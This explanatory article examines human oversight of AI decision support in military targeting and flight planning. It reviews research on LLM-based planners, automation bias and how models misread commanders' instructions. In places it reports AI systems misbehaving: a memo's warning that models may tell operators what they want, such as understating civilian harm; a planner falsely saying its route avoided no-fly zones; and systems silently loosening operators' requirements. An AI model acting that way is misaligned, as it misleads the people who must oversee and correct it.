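# Human oversight of AI decision support in military and aviation operations

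## What is AI decision support, and what does overseeing it involve?

AI decision support is the use of artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a decision that a person then formally makes. Airlines use it to plan flights, and armed forces use it to sort intelligence, compare plans and propose targets. An operator is a person, such as a pilot, dispatcher, analyst or commander, who uses the system for a task. Human oversight is the operator's informed ability to understand, question, change or stop what the system proposes or does.

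A flight planner, for example, may need a route from Madrid to Helsinki on a stormy afternoon. The software reads the forecast, the winds at each altitude, the list of closed airspace and the weight of the aircraft. It works out several routes and puts one at the top, with its flight time and fuel. The planner decides whether to use it. If storms along that route tend to build faster than forecast, the planner may pick a longer one or add fuel.

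Military decision support works in a similar way, but the stakes are higher. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only weapons already in position, and the new plan involves a larger blast radius. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

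That decision is theirs, but the software supplied the target, its rank, the options and the damage estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The flight planner also depends on software, but can check a weather radar and will know by evening whether the forecast was right, whereas a targeting officer may never learn for certain who was in the building.

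*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts military systems by whether they mainly describe and analyse, predict, or prescribe, meaning recommend an action. A map of reported enemy positions is descriptive. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, was predictive. It reportedly used phone records to score people in Pakistan on how closely their movements and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. The ranked strike options in the memo are prescriptive. Each option is a course of action, which is a candidate plan for a commander to consider when choosing what to do.

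Armed forces used decision-support software long before AI. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed follows a fixed rule and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data can handle messier questions, but it is often hard to trace how they reached an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software helps. Designers who aim to improve a person's judgement rather than replace the person call their goal augmentation. Measurement is needed to show whether they have achieved it, and the demanding standard is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

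### Autopilots, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autopilot, by contrast, moves the controls to hold the height and heading the crew set, without needing their approval for each movement. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system that independently carries out a function a human used to perform. An autopilot fits this definition well.

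Autonomous weapons also act without an operator's approval, in their case by using force. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use versions of this definition, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Even Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and hunts for enemy radars, arguably qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

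A decision-support system gives someone information, and that person or another machine must turn it into physical action. The system need not be connected to a weapon. This matters legally because the Department of Defense directive that sets Pentagon policy in this area, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), concerns functions in weapon systems.

People usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts unsupervised. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two arrangements to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon still classes an operator-supervised weapon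 as autonomous, since it can select and engage targets unless someone overrides it.

The same hardware can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on the operating procedure. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, who can intervene in a mission that the drone can otherwise complete by itself. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator is in the loop and makes the final decision on whether to engage.

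Decision support can also drift toward autonomy in practice, when operators accept nearly every recommendation. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who accepts 99 stops at most one error, so at least nine go through. Although a human formally decided every case, the results are almost the same as if the system had acted alone.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. An operator who accepts 99 of 100 recommendations has made no mistakes if the one refused was the only wrong one. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it omits, instead of checking other evidence. A planner with this bias may approve a bad route because the software ranked it first, or overlook a closed runway because the software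 gave no warning. Experiments have found the bias in trained professionals as well as novices.

Nominal review is approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to find and stop an error. Nadibaidze and colleagues report the worry that people in fast-moving operations could become "rubber stamps", and they stress that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that human's involvement. The fault sometimes lies in the job rather than the reviewer. Training might make a careless reviewer more careful, but it can't help someone who has nothing to check the system's output against.

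### Four functions that software can take over

The loop shows where a person gives approval, but it shows very little about how much of the work behind that approval a machine has done. An older model from engineering psychology describes this division of work better. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what an automated system can do into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can set each function independently, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies the model to the systems described so far.

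| Function | Flight-planning software | Target-recommendation software | Autopilot | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects forecasts, winds and airspace closures | Software collects intercepts, images and posts | Sensors read height and heading | Onboard sensors scan an area |
| Analysing it | Software computes time and fuel for each route | Software identifies objects and estimates civilian harm | Computer measures drift from the crew's settings | Software classifies what the sensors detect |
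| Choosing | Software ranks routes; the planner chooses | Software ranks targets and options; officers choose | Crew choose the settings; computer picks the control movements | Software selects the target |
| Acting | Crew fly the route | Personnel carry out the strike | Computer moves the controls | Weapon engages the target |

In both decision-support columns a person still chooses, but software does most of the gathering and analysis. The person can lose some control at those stages even if the approval procedure stays the same. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, set out to automate the analysis of drone video, which analysts had previously gone through themselves. The US military had more than four million hours of this video by 2019. When software goes through the footage, analysts judge what it flags and may never see an object it misses.

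Parasuraman and colleagues anticipated this kind of change. In their account, automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. They therefore want designers to judge a proposed level of automation primarily by its consequences for human performance, with the machine's reliability and the severity of bad outcomes among the secondary criteria. Their model is weaker for recent systems because it treats analysis and choice as separate settings, whereas a system that combines many analytical steps into a single recommendation has already made much of the choice.

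Large language models, which are AI models trained on text to interpret and produce ordinary language, make it easier to combine these functions in one system. One model can summarise reports, answer questions about them and draft courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System software. Developers often add retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model passages from a document store to base its answer on. For a planner, those passages might come from an aircraft manual or the day's airspace notices.

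The operator can then state a goal in a sentence. A flight planner might type, "Stay out of the closed airspace, land before the crew's duty hours run out, and save fuel where you can." The airspace and duty hours are hard constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet. Saving fuel is a preference, which the planner may trade against others, such as an earlier arrival. The difference isn't always clear in ordinary language. "Avoid the storms" could be either, and the software has to treat it as one or the other before it can rank plans.

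### From intelligence to strike

Military targeting is a long process, and the commander's approval comes late in it. Armed forces divide it differently, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Analysts collect intelligence from satellites, drones, intercepted communications and other sources.
2. They identify a person, object or building as a possible target and put it forward.
3. Others vet the candidate: they check the identification and whether the law permits an attack.
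4. Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
5. A commander approves or refuses the strike, often with a lawyer's advice.
6. Forces carry out the strike and assess the result.

The steps overlap and repeat because a target may move or new information may arrive at any point. Officers often describe the process using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. In theory, AI can contribute in every phase, and much of its appeal to armed forces is that it could help them complete the loop faster than an opponent.

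Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, most of what determines whether a strike hits the right place happens before a commander sees the file. An error at the second step, such as relying on an old photograph of a building that has since changed use, can go undetected even if the damage calculation is correct and the approver is conscientious. Software can contribute to such errors even if it never recommends a strike. Skynet's scores, for example, reportedly informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of the process that picked the targets.

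### What the person needs

To actually oversee such a process, a person needs information independent of the system, an understanding of its limits, time, the authority to refuse, and a way to stop the action.

A check can easily lose its independence without the person doing it noticing. An analyst who checks a flagged building by reading the system's own summary of the evidence is only rereading the system's claim. Looking at the original image is better, but if the mistake is in the image, or in the database used to label it, the analyst needs another source. The flight planner's radar is useful because it doesn't depend on the forecast that the software used.

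Understanding a system's limits means knowing where it tends to go wrong, so that an operator knows which numbers to doubt. This is more practical than knowing how the system works inside. A stated confidence of 90 percent should mean that about one in ten such identifications is wrong, but a figure that was accurate in one region may not be accurate in another. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system rewarded in training for decisions that follow existing doctrine, which may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. They also warn that a model may produce the answers operators want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm. Researchers have seen these kinds of failure in experiments with advanced models, but the memo presents them as plausible rather than established in military systems.

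Of the things oversight requires, time conflicts most with the reason for buying the software, which is speed. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Faster software doesn't have to reduce the time for review. If it sorts a week's images in an hour, analysts could have more time for the doubtful ones. But the commander has to set that time aside, and pressure to produce more targets makes that harder.

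An operator has authority to refuse if they can delay the action by saying no, regardless of how the software ranked it or who is waiting for an answer. An analyst who may record a doubt but can't delay the strike lacks this authority. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable individual for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would establish who answers for a mistake, but it would protect civilians only if that individual could also refuse.

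The last requirement is that people can still intervene after approval. An airline can radio a new route to a crew in flight, and a pilot can disconnect the autopilot. For weapons, the Pentagon's directive requires that people be able to intervene if one begins to operate in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. How useful that ability is depends on the weapon and on how quickly the facts change. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is uncertain whether that approval allows the swarm to search for the tanks one by one.

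## How does a language model turn an operator's words into a plan?

Before software can rank plans, it has to convert the operator's sentence into hard constraints and weighted preferences. A small invented example shows how much this conversion can matter.

Suppose an aircraft can take either of two routes past a no-fly zone. Route A is 190 km long and passes 2 km from the zone at its closest point. Route B is 197 km long and stays 5 km away. The operator has typed, "Stay well clear of the zone." If the software treats this as a preference, it might give each route a cost and recommend the cheaper one:

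cost = distance − w × clearance

Here w is the number of extra kilometres of flying that one more kilometre of clearance is worth. Route A scores 190 − 2w and route B scores 197 − 5w, and the software recommends the route with the lower score. B's score is lower only if 3w is greater than 7, so w must exceed 7/3, or about 2.33. The software therefore recommends A when w is 2 and B when w is 3.

The operator typed "stay well clear" and never mentioned w, so the recommendation depends on an exchange rate between distance and safety margin that nobody stated. If the operator had typed "keep at least 4 km away", the software could have treated this as a hard constraint and excluded route A whatever the value of w. But the same rule would also exclude a much shorter route with 3.9 km of clearance, and a 6 km minimum would leave no route at all.

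Developers have used language models for planning in three main ways. In some systems, the model writes the plan itself. In others, it finds and explains the relevant rules, and the operator does the planning. In a third group, the model translates the operator's request into a formal problem, which conventional software then solves.

### The model writes the plan

FRAMe is a flight planner for electric aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis. *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

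1. The operator uploads a map file that marks the origin, the destination, the airspace the aircraft may use and the no-fly zones. The operator also types a preference, such as "Maximize clearance from hazardous polygons."
2. The software turns the map into text by listing the coordinates of every corner. It adds standing instructions, which tell the model to connect the two points and to move any segment that crosses a zone.
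3. The software searches its memory for earlier plans and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt.
4. The language model writes a list of waypoints, which are the points the aircraft will fly between, and a short explanation of the route.
5. Geometric code checks that the route joins the right two points, stays inside the permitted airspace and crosses no zone.
6. A second model, which can read images, looks at a drawing of the route and judges whether it fits the preference.
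7. The operator can comment on the plan. The software then stores the plan along with the reviews.

The memory search in step 3 is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. An embedding model converts each preference into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The software then compares the new preference p with each stored preference h using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (p · h) / (|p| |h|)

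The distance is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. In the tests, FRAMe retrieved the two plans with the smallest distances. It searches only earlier plans for an identical map, with the same zones, origin and destination. This prevents the model from copying a route that suited a slightly different map, but it also means the memory can't help when a no-fly zone has just been added to the map.

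The geometric checks in step 5 are ordinary calculations, so they are reliable as long as the map file is correct. But the published algorithm stores the results and returns the waypoints even if a check fails. It has no step that withholds an invalid route or sends it back for correction. Tabrizian and colleagues write in their conclusion that the reviewing agent "gates" validity, but in the algorithm the agent only reports on validity.

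One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The model o4-mini had to find the shortest route across a map with four no-fly zones. Its plan placed a turn just south of one zone's south-western corner and included the explanation that the flight path "stays clear of all hazardous polygons". The turn was outside the zone, but the next leg ran north-east, and about 17 km of it was inside the zone according to the published coordinates. The geometric check marked the plan invalid, and FRAMe returned it with that mark attached. An operator who relied on the explanation would have approved a route through closed airspace. The web version of FRAMe connects to ground-control software for small drones, so whoever runs it has to make sure that a flagged route is not flown.

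Tabrizian and colleagues tested the system on maps of the Dallas–Fort Worth area with two, four or seven no-fly zones, which they called easy, medium and hard. They tested four language models as the planner, each on its own, with retrieval, and with both retrieval and review. The operator preferred the shortest distance, the fewest waypoints or the most clearance. Before the test, the team filled the memory with valid plans from 150 warm-up runs, then froze it so that plans from the test couldn't influence later ones. The table gives the percentage of plans that passed the geometric checks.

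| Planner | Model alone | Full system | Full system, hard maps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 | 93.8 | 85.3 |
| o4-mini | 84.4 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| o3-mini | 79.6 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 55.6 | between 52 and 60 |

Even at 93.8 percent, about one plan in sixteen breaks a rule. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, did far worse than the others. Tabrizian and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction-following on maps with tight geometry. They also ran A*, a classical algorithm that searches a grid for the best-scoring permitted path. All of its plans were valid because its search excludes any path that crosses a zone.

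The review step improved validity for every model, but it is unclear how. Tabrizian and colleagues mention revisions driven by the reviewing agent, but their algorithm has no revision step. The benefit may have come from the reviews stored with earlier plans, which the planner receives when the software retrieves those plans. Retrieval without review was less dependable, and o3-mini's validity fell from 79.6 to 79.1 percent when the team added retrieval alone.

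The models also responded unevenly to preferences. When the operator asked for routes to keep their distance from the zones, o4-mini's average distance from the nearest zone rose from 5.58 km alone to 6.07 km in the full system. For o3-mini it fell, from 5.88 km alone to 5.35 km with retrieval and 4.52 km with retrieval and review. Tabrizian and colleagues suggest that the system prioritized fixing violations over keeping a distance. The calculation may also have contributed, because the averages included only valid plans and the full system produced more of them. If the additional plans came mostly from crowded maps, where routes have little room, they would lower the average even if no individual route moved closer to a zone.

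Averaged over all three preferences, every model kept further from the zones than A*, which left 1.91 km of clearance on routes of about 190 km. But the comparison favours the models, because A* was not set up to seek clearance. If a programmer had given it a cost like the one in the invented example, it would have traded distance for clearance too. FRAMe's advantage is that an operator can ask for clearance without writing a formula. However, the operator then has no w to look up and can only infer the exchange rate from the routes the model produces. That rate may also change from one request to the next.

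These tests were all simulations, with fixed zones and no weather, other traffic or battery limits. A valid plan only had to avoid the zones on the map, and a dispatcher would require much more before a flight. No human raters checked the image review. The reviewing model, o4-mini, was also one of the four planners, and Tabrizian and colleagues acknowledge that models used as judges can favour their own work.

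### The model looks up the rules

Some operators need an answer about procedure more than a finished plan. Image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, for example, identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by comparing what they see, such as the size of a reflector, with descriptions in a technical manual. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant that answers questions from such manuals and runs on a computer with no internet connection, because the analysts can't send classified material to an outside service. The assistant retrieves and explains the doctrine, and the analyst decides what is in the photograph.

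Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the manuals into overlapping passages and computes a vector for each one. It also reads the labels printed on diagrams and uses a small vision model to caption each diagram, so that a text search can find the diagrams. It stores each passage with its document title and page number.

Retrieval then takes place in two stages. The software first compares the question's vector with those of the passages and selects the 20 closest. This is fast but rough, because the software computed each passage's vector without using the question. A second model then processes the question together with each of the 20 passages and scores how well the passage matches. It drops passages with very low scores and keeps at most five. The language model writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites them.

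The citations let an analyst check the answer against the relevant page of the manual. This works well if the model has misread a passage or an automatic caption describes a diagram wrongly, because the analyst can look at the original. It works less well if retrieval has missed an important passage. Suppose the manual describes a type of radar on one page and lists an exception forty pages later. If only the first page is among the five passages retrieved, the answer can match its source and still be wrong, and the citation won't lead the analyst to the exception.

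Analysts can also change how the assistant behaves by giving an answer a thumbs-down and adding a comment. The software turns the comment into a standing rule and includes it in later prompts. It can hold up to 15 of these rules. During testing, a reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, and the assistant began using them within two turns.

That rule affected only the layout. But the software uses comments directly, and Dantas and colleagues describe no step in which a second person approves them. An analyst who was wrong about how to tell two radars apart could enter the mistake as a rule. Later answers might follow that rule while citing the manual, and a reader would have no obvious reason to suspect that a colleague's comment had shaped them. A unit using such a system could reduce this risk by showing the active rules next to each answer and having someone review them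 regularly.

For their pilot study, Dantas and colleagues gave four analysts a ten-question multiple-choice test on the fundamentals of electromagnetic waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual but not the assistant. Three answered all ten questions correctly and the fourth got eight. They took 15 to 42 minutes, with an average of 26.5. The assistant got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Its score equaled only the lowest of the four analysts' scores and was below their average of 9.5, although Dantas and colleagues describe it in their abstract as matching the human score of 8/10.

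The assistant took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write a justification of two to four lines, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes. That is still faster than the average analyst but slower than the quickest one. Much of the delay came from running a fairly large model on a laptop, so better hardware would shorten it. The study didn't measure the additional time an analyst would need to read and check the justifications.

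The pilot also didn't test analysts who were using the assistant. Dantas and colleagues plan to do that next, with the same people and a more realistic task, writing a reconnaissance report. The analysts have already written one such report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, so there is a good case for helping them. But the pilot doesn't show whether the assistant would lighten the work, or whether its two wrong answers would mislead analysts who would have scored ten on their own.

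### The model translates, and a solver plans

The third approach limits the language model to filling in a form and leaves the planning to conventional algorithms. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in NELV, a planning system for drones ranging from small patrol aircraft to cargo drones that need a runway.

In their patrol example, a pilot types a request to check all the forests within 5 km of Purdue University. The form for this kind of mission has four fields: starting point, target, range and number of drones. The model enters "Purdue University", "forests" and 5,000 metres. The pilot hasn't given a number of drones, so the system assumes one. When the pilot adds that five are available, the model changes only that field. A map service then finds the forests, and a routing program divides them among the drones.

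Longer missions need more planning. One algorithm chooses the stops, for instance the airports where a drone should refuel, and a second finds a detailed path between them. The second algorithm generates many candidate paths, scores them and shifts them toward the best ones found so far. The score is a cost like the one in the route example, except that it has more terms and that Yuan and colleagues publish the weights:

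cost = 10 × violations + 1 × detour + 0.05 × weather risk + 0.1 × ground risk

The detour term is 1 minus the ratio of the shortest possible path length to the actual length. Both risks are fractions of a reference level. Anyone can use the weights to work out how much extra distance the planner will accept to avoid a risk. If the direct path carries the full reference level of weather risk and another path carries none, avoiding the weather saves 0.05. The detour term reaches 0.05 when a path is about 5.3 percent longer than the direct one, so on a 200 km leg the planner would fly at most 10 or 11 km further to avoid the weather. A pilot might think this is far too little, but can find the number and dispute it.

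The violations term covers restricted airspace and turns that are too sharp for the aircraft. Its weight is high enough that no improvement in the other terms can offset a violation. But the planner only penalizes violations heavily rather than forbidding them, so a search that gets stuck can still return a path that breaks a limit.

Yuan and colleagues planned missions between 1,000 random pairs of airports in Indiana and 1,000 more across the continental United States. The planner succeeded on 97.4 percent of the Indiana missions and 97.7 percent of the long-range ones, though nobody flew them. All 26 failures in Indiana were paths that entered restricted airspace. The planner could place only two free waypoints on each leg, which was often too few to route a path through the narrow gaps between neighbouring airports. Of the 23 long-range failures, 17 involved restricted airspace, and most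 of the others involved turns that the aircraft couldn't make. The software flagged the failed plans as it produced them, so it could search again or pass them to the pilot before take-off.

They are also weak evidence of whether the form was right. Yuan and colleagues tested that separately, on a public dataset of conversations in which users specify details such as places and times. The best of eight language models filled in 86.5 percent of the values correctly. The conversations weren't about aviation, so the rate for pilots' instructions could be higher or lower. The planner can't catch wrong values, so if the form names the wrong airport, the algorithms will find an efficient, legal route to that airport.

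A fixed form also can't record requests its designers didn't anticipate. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a pilot who mentions that "this is an urgent medicine delivery". Their system has no field for urgency, so the remark doesn't affect the route. FRAMe's planner would at least have received the remark, although an operator couldn't be sure whether or how it had affected the plan.

A more expressive formal language can keep more of the request. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) translate instructions into signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. For example, the invented instruction "reach the landing pad within 60 seconds and never enter the hospital's airspace" becomes two conditions. The drone must be at the pad at some moment between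 0 and 60 seconds, and it must be outside the hospital's airspace at every moment. A solver then looks for a flight path that satisfies both conditions and that the drone can physically fly.

Ping and colleagues trained a small language model for the translation and tested it on about 4,000 unseen instructions. Its formula exactly matched the reference answer 98 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for the same model without the special training. They also flew the complete system on a real quadcopter in a search-and-rescue task. In the translation test, the formula didn't match for the other 2 percent, or about 80 instructions, and some errors of this kind are hard to spot. For example, if the operator asks for 60 seconds and the formula allows 90, the formula is still valid, and the solver will produce a path that meets it.

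If no path satisfies every condition, the solver identifies a minimal set of conflicting conditions. For each conflict, the language model chooses whether to loosen the timing or the physical requirement, such as how close the drone must get to its target. The solver then calculates how much to loosen it, keeping the change as small as possible. The system never loosens the rules for avoiding obstacles and no-fly zones.

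This is a sensible division of labour, but it takes a decision away from the operator. In the published process, nobody asks the operator whether arriving late would be better than stopping short of the target. A medic waiting for blood might accept a drop 50 metres away but not a five-minute delay. In the route example, a 6 km minimum ruled out both routes. A system like this one would keep that minimum if its designers had classed it as a safety condition, but could reduce it without telling the operator if they had classed it as part of the task.

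### Where errors enter and who can see them

The table compares the three main examples.

| | FRAMe | Brazilian assistant | NELV |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Waypoints and an explanation | An answer with citations | Entries in a form |
| Where the model's work can go wrong | A leg crosses a zone, or the route neglects the preference | The answer misreads a passage or lacks one that retrieval missed | An entry is wrong, or the form has no field for a wish |
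| What software checks | Endpoints, airspace and zones | Relevance of the passages, but not yet the answer | Airspace, turns and fuel |
| What the operator can inspect | The route on a map | The cited pages | The form, the route and the path, one after another |

NELV's main advantage for oversight is that it separates interpreting the request from planning. A pilot can read four entries in a few seconds and see that the airport is wrong. FRAMe shows the interpretation and the plan together, as a line on a map. A line that crosses a zone is easy to see, but one that passes closer to a zone than the operator wanted may look reasonable. The hardest errors to notice in any of the three systems are omissions, such as a missing exception in the manual or the lost remark about urgent medicine, because the operator has to remember what should be there.

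A solver can also stop some of the model's errors before they do harm. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) tested this in searches for missing people. When the language model assigned the drones directly, it completed only two of five runs, too few runs to estimate a success rate. In the combined design, the model ranks the areas to search and an optimiser assigns the drones. The model still broke the rules in 26.3 percent of its outputs, and a different model, Qwen Plus, did so in 50 percent. But the optimiser filtered out invalid priorities before any drone acted on them, which FRAMe's checks don't do. The filter catches only outputs that break a rule, so the optimiser will still send drones to the wrong area if the model gives that area top priority.

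### Approving the plan

The operator has to catch errors that no rule can, but not every drone interface gives the operator a chance to stop them. In NELV, the pilot accepts the form, the route and the path separately before uploading the mission. This takes more clicks than a single approval, but it lets the pilot correct a wrong entry before the planner builds a route from it.

Other interfaces have no such pause. *Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to plan a drone's task and another to execute it. The published main loop passes the plan from the first to the second without an approval step. That may be reasonable for a toy-sized drone photographing a kitchen, but the same loop in a larger aircraft would leave the operator watching for mistakes after take-off.

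In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of putting a human in the loop. Their system controls three drones that map a disaster area, search it for survivors and relay communications. The operator describes the mission by voice or by marking a map. The language model then presents a short summary of its plan, the reasoning behind it (which the operator can open if needed) and the code that the drones will run. The code runs only after the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects the plan and gives a reason, such as "Avoid the northwest quadrant", the system treats the reason as a high-priority constraint and plans again.

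Ten drone operators each tried four versions of the task in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials. With operator review, 94 percent of missions succeeded, compared with 62 percent when the system executed its first plan without review. Operators who wrote the control code by hand succeeded 87 percent of the time but took almost three times as long as those using the full system. Review added only a little over a minute to missions that otherwise lasted about six and a half minutes.

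Only part of the rise from 62 to 94 percent came from operators catching the model's mistakes. The scenes included zones of dangerous wind that appeared at random after the first minute. Collisions with these zones ended 19 percent of the unreviewed missions, badly placed relay drones ended 12 percent, and errors in finding a path around obstacles ended 7 percent. Operators could steer around the wind because they had information that the model lacked, such as a weather alert. If they had corrected every relay and path error but known nothing about the wind, the success rate would have reached about 81 percent, so the other 13 or so points depended on that extra information.

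This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, since real operators often know things that the software doesn't. But the trials recorded whether missions succeeded, not what share of faulty plans the operators noticed. Ji and colleagues report that the system replanned successfully in 97 percent of the cases operators flagged, but this figure leaves out any faulty plans that operators approved. Developers of newer interfaces have not yet measured how often operators notice faulty plans either. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which turns a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, lists a user study of error detection among its next steps.

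## Where do language models misread goals and constraints?

A language model misreads an instruction when its plan fits its own interpretation but the operator meant something else. This differs from breaking a rule it was given, as FRAMe's planner did when it sent a route through a marked no-fly zone.

Many misreadings begin with an underspecified instruction. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine what the system should do. An instruction can therefore be clear only to someone who has seen the map.

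### Five kinds of misreading

Suppose a pilot has ejected over a valley, and an officer is directing several drones through a language model. The officer types, "Send the nearest drone to the crash site." One drone is 8 km away but has to fly around a ridge. Another is 11 km away but has a clear path and would arrive first. "Nearest" is ambiguous, and the model sends the closer drone when the officer wanted the earlier arrival.

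Some constraints are too obvious for the operator to state. For example, the closer of two drones may be relaying radio messages for a patrol under fire. Nobody on the shift would consider moving it, so the operator doesn't think to tell the model to leave it alone.

Instructions can also conflict. The officer wants the drone to stay below 100 metres to avoid detection and to keep the crash site in view throughout. A hill blocks the view from that height, so the drone must either climb or lose sight of the site. The software may choose between them without telling the officer. Ping and colleagues built a navigation system that similarly loosens task requirements by itself.

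A goal can become outdated while a system is still pursuing it. Suppose an officer tells a drone to search until it finds a missing pilot. A helicopter picks up the pilot 20 minutes later, but nobody updates the instruction, so the drone keeps searching and uses battery power needed for the next mission. Outdated target records cause a more dangerous version of this problem.

The last kind of misreading affects the information the officer receives. An analyst reports a person near the wreck who is "probably the pilot, but the thermal image is poor". The model's summary reads, "Pilot located near the wreck." The summary is shorter and clearer than the report, but it leaves out the analyst's doubt. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, warn that models present even wrong outputs in fluent, confident prose, so an untrained operator has difficulty telling a reliable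 recommendation from a plausible invention.

Researchers have studied missing information more than the other problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test called Noisy-ToolBench, in which models that operate software tools tended to make up missing details when they should have asked for them. One remedy is to let the model leave fields blank. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft that approach one another, the model fills in only the fields that the command explicitly supports. A blank is easier to notice than a plausible guess, such as NELV's default of one drone, but a form is unlikely to have a field for a constraint like "don't take the relay drone".

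### Commander's intent

Armed forces have an established way to handle situations that orders don't cover. Under mission command, a commander says what to achieve and leaves subordinates to work out how. This depends on the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. The statement can also cover constraints, assumptions and resources.

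For the rescue, the intent might be, "Get the pilot out alive before the enemy patrol reaches the valley, without weakening support for troops in contact." A human drone operator could use this to resolve most of the earlier problems, inferring that arrival time matters more than distance, that the relay drone should stay where it is, and that the search ends once the helicopter has the pilot. If the hill blocks the view, the operator can judge whether losing sight of the pilot for a minute is worse than alerting the patrol.

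A sentence this short works because the subordinate already knows so much. Someone who has trained with the unit knows how it uses particular words and which rules it relaxes under pressure. They may have watched the commander reject plans in exercises, so they can guess how the commander would react to a new one. They also hear radio traffic that nobody has entered into a computer, and they know when to call back for guidance.

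A language model may have learned the doctrine from its training text, and an operator can paste the intent into the prompt. But the model may not have the unit's habits or the last hour's radio traffic. Developers can supply some of this with live data and standing instructions if they know what to include. The most obvious constraints are easy to leave out because the people writing the instructions take them for granted.

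A model can also fall back on a familiar pattern when the situation has changed. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that in its Napoleonic wargames, the AI player in charge of France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Human subordinates misread orders too, but a good one asks when unsure, and researchers have been trying to get models to do the same.

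### Deciding when to ask

A system can decide whether to ask for clarification by estimating how many readings of an instruction remain plausible. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) developed an early version of this method for household robots in *Introspective Planning*.

1. The model lists several actions that might satisfy the instruction.
2. The software retrieves the three most similar examples from a collection of 400. Each example explains why certain actions were valid, based on labels that people had supplied.
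3. The model uses these examples to reason about the options and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. The software discards options below a threshold. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The team ran the model on 400 calibration tasks for which they knew what the user wanted, and calculated a score for each one:

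score = 1 − confidence in the option the user wanted

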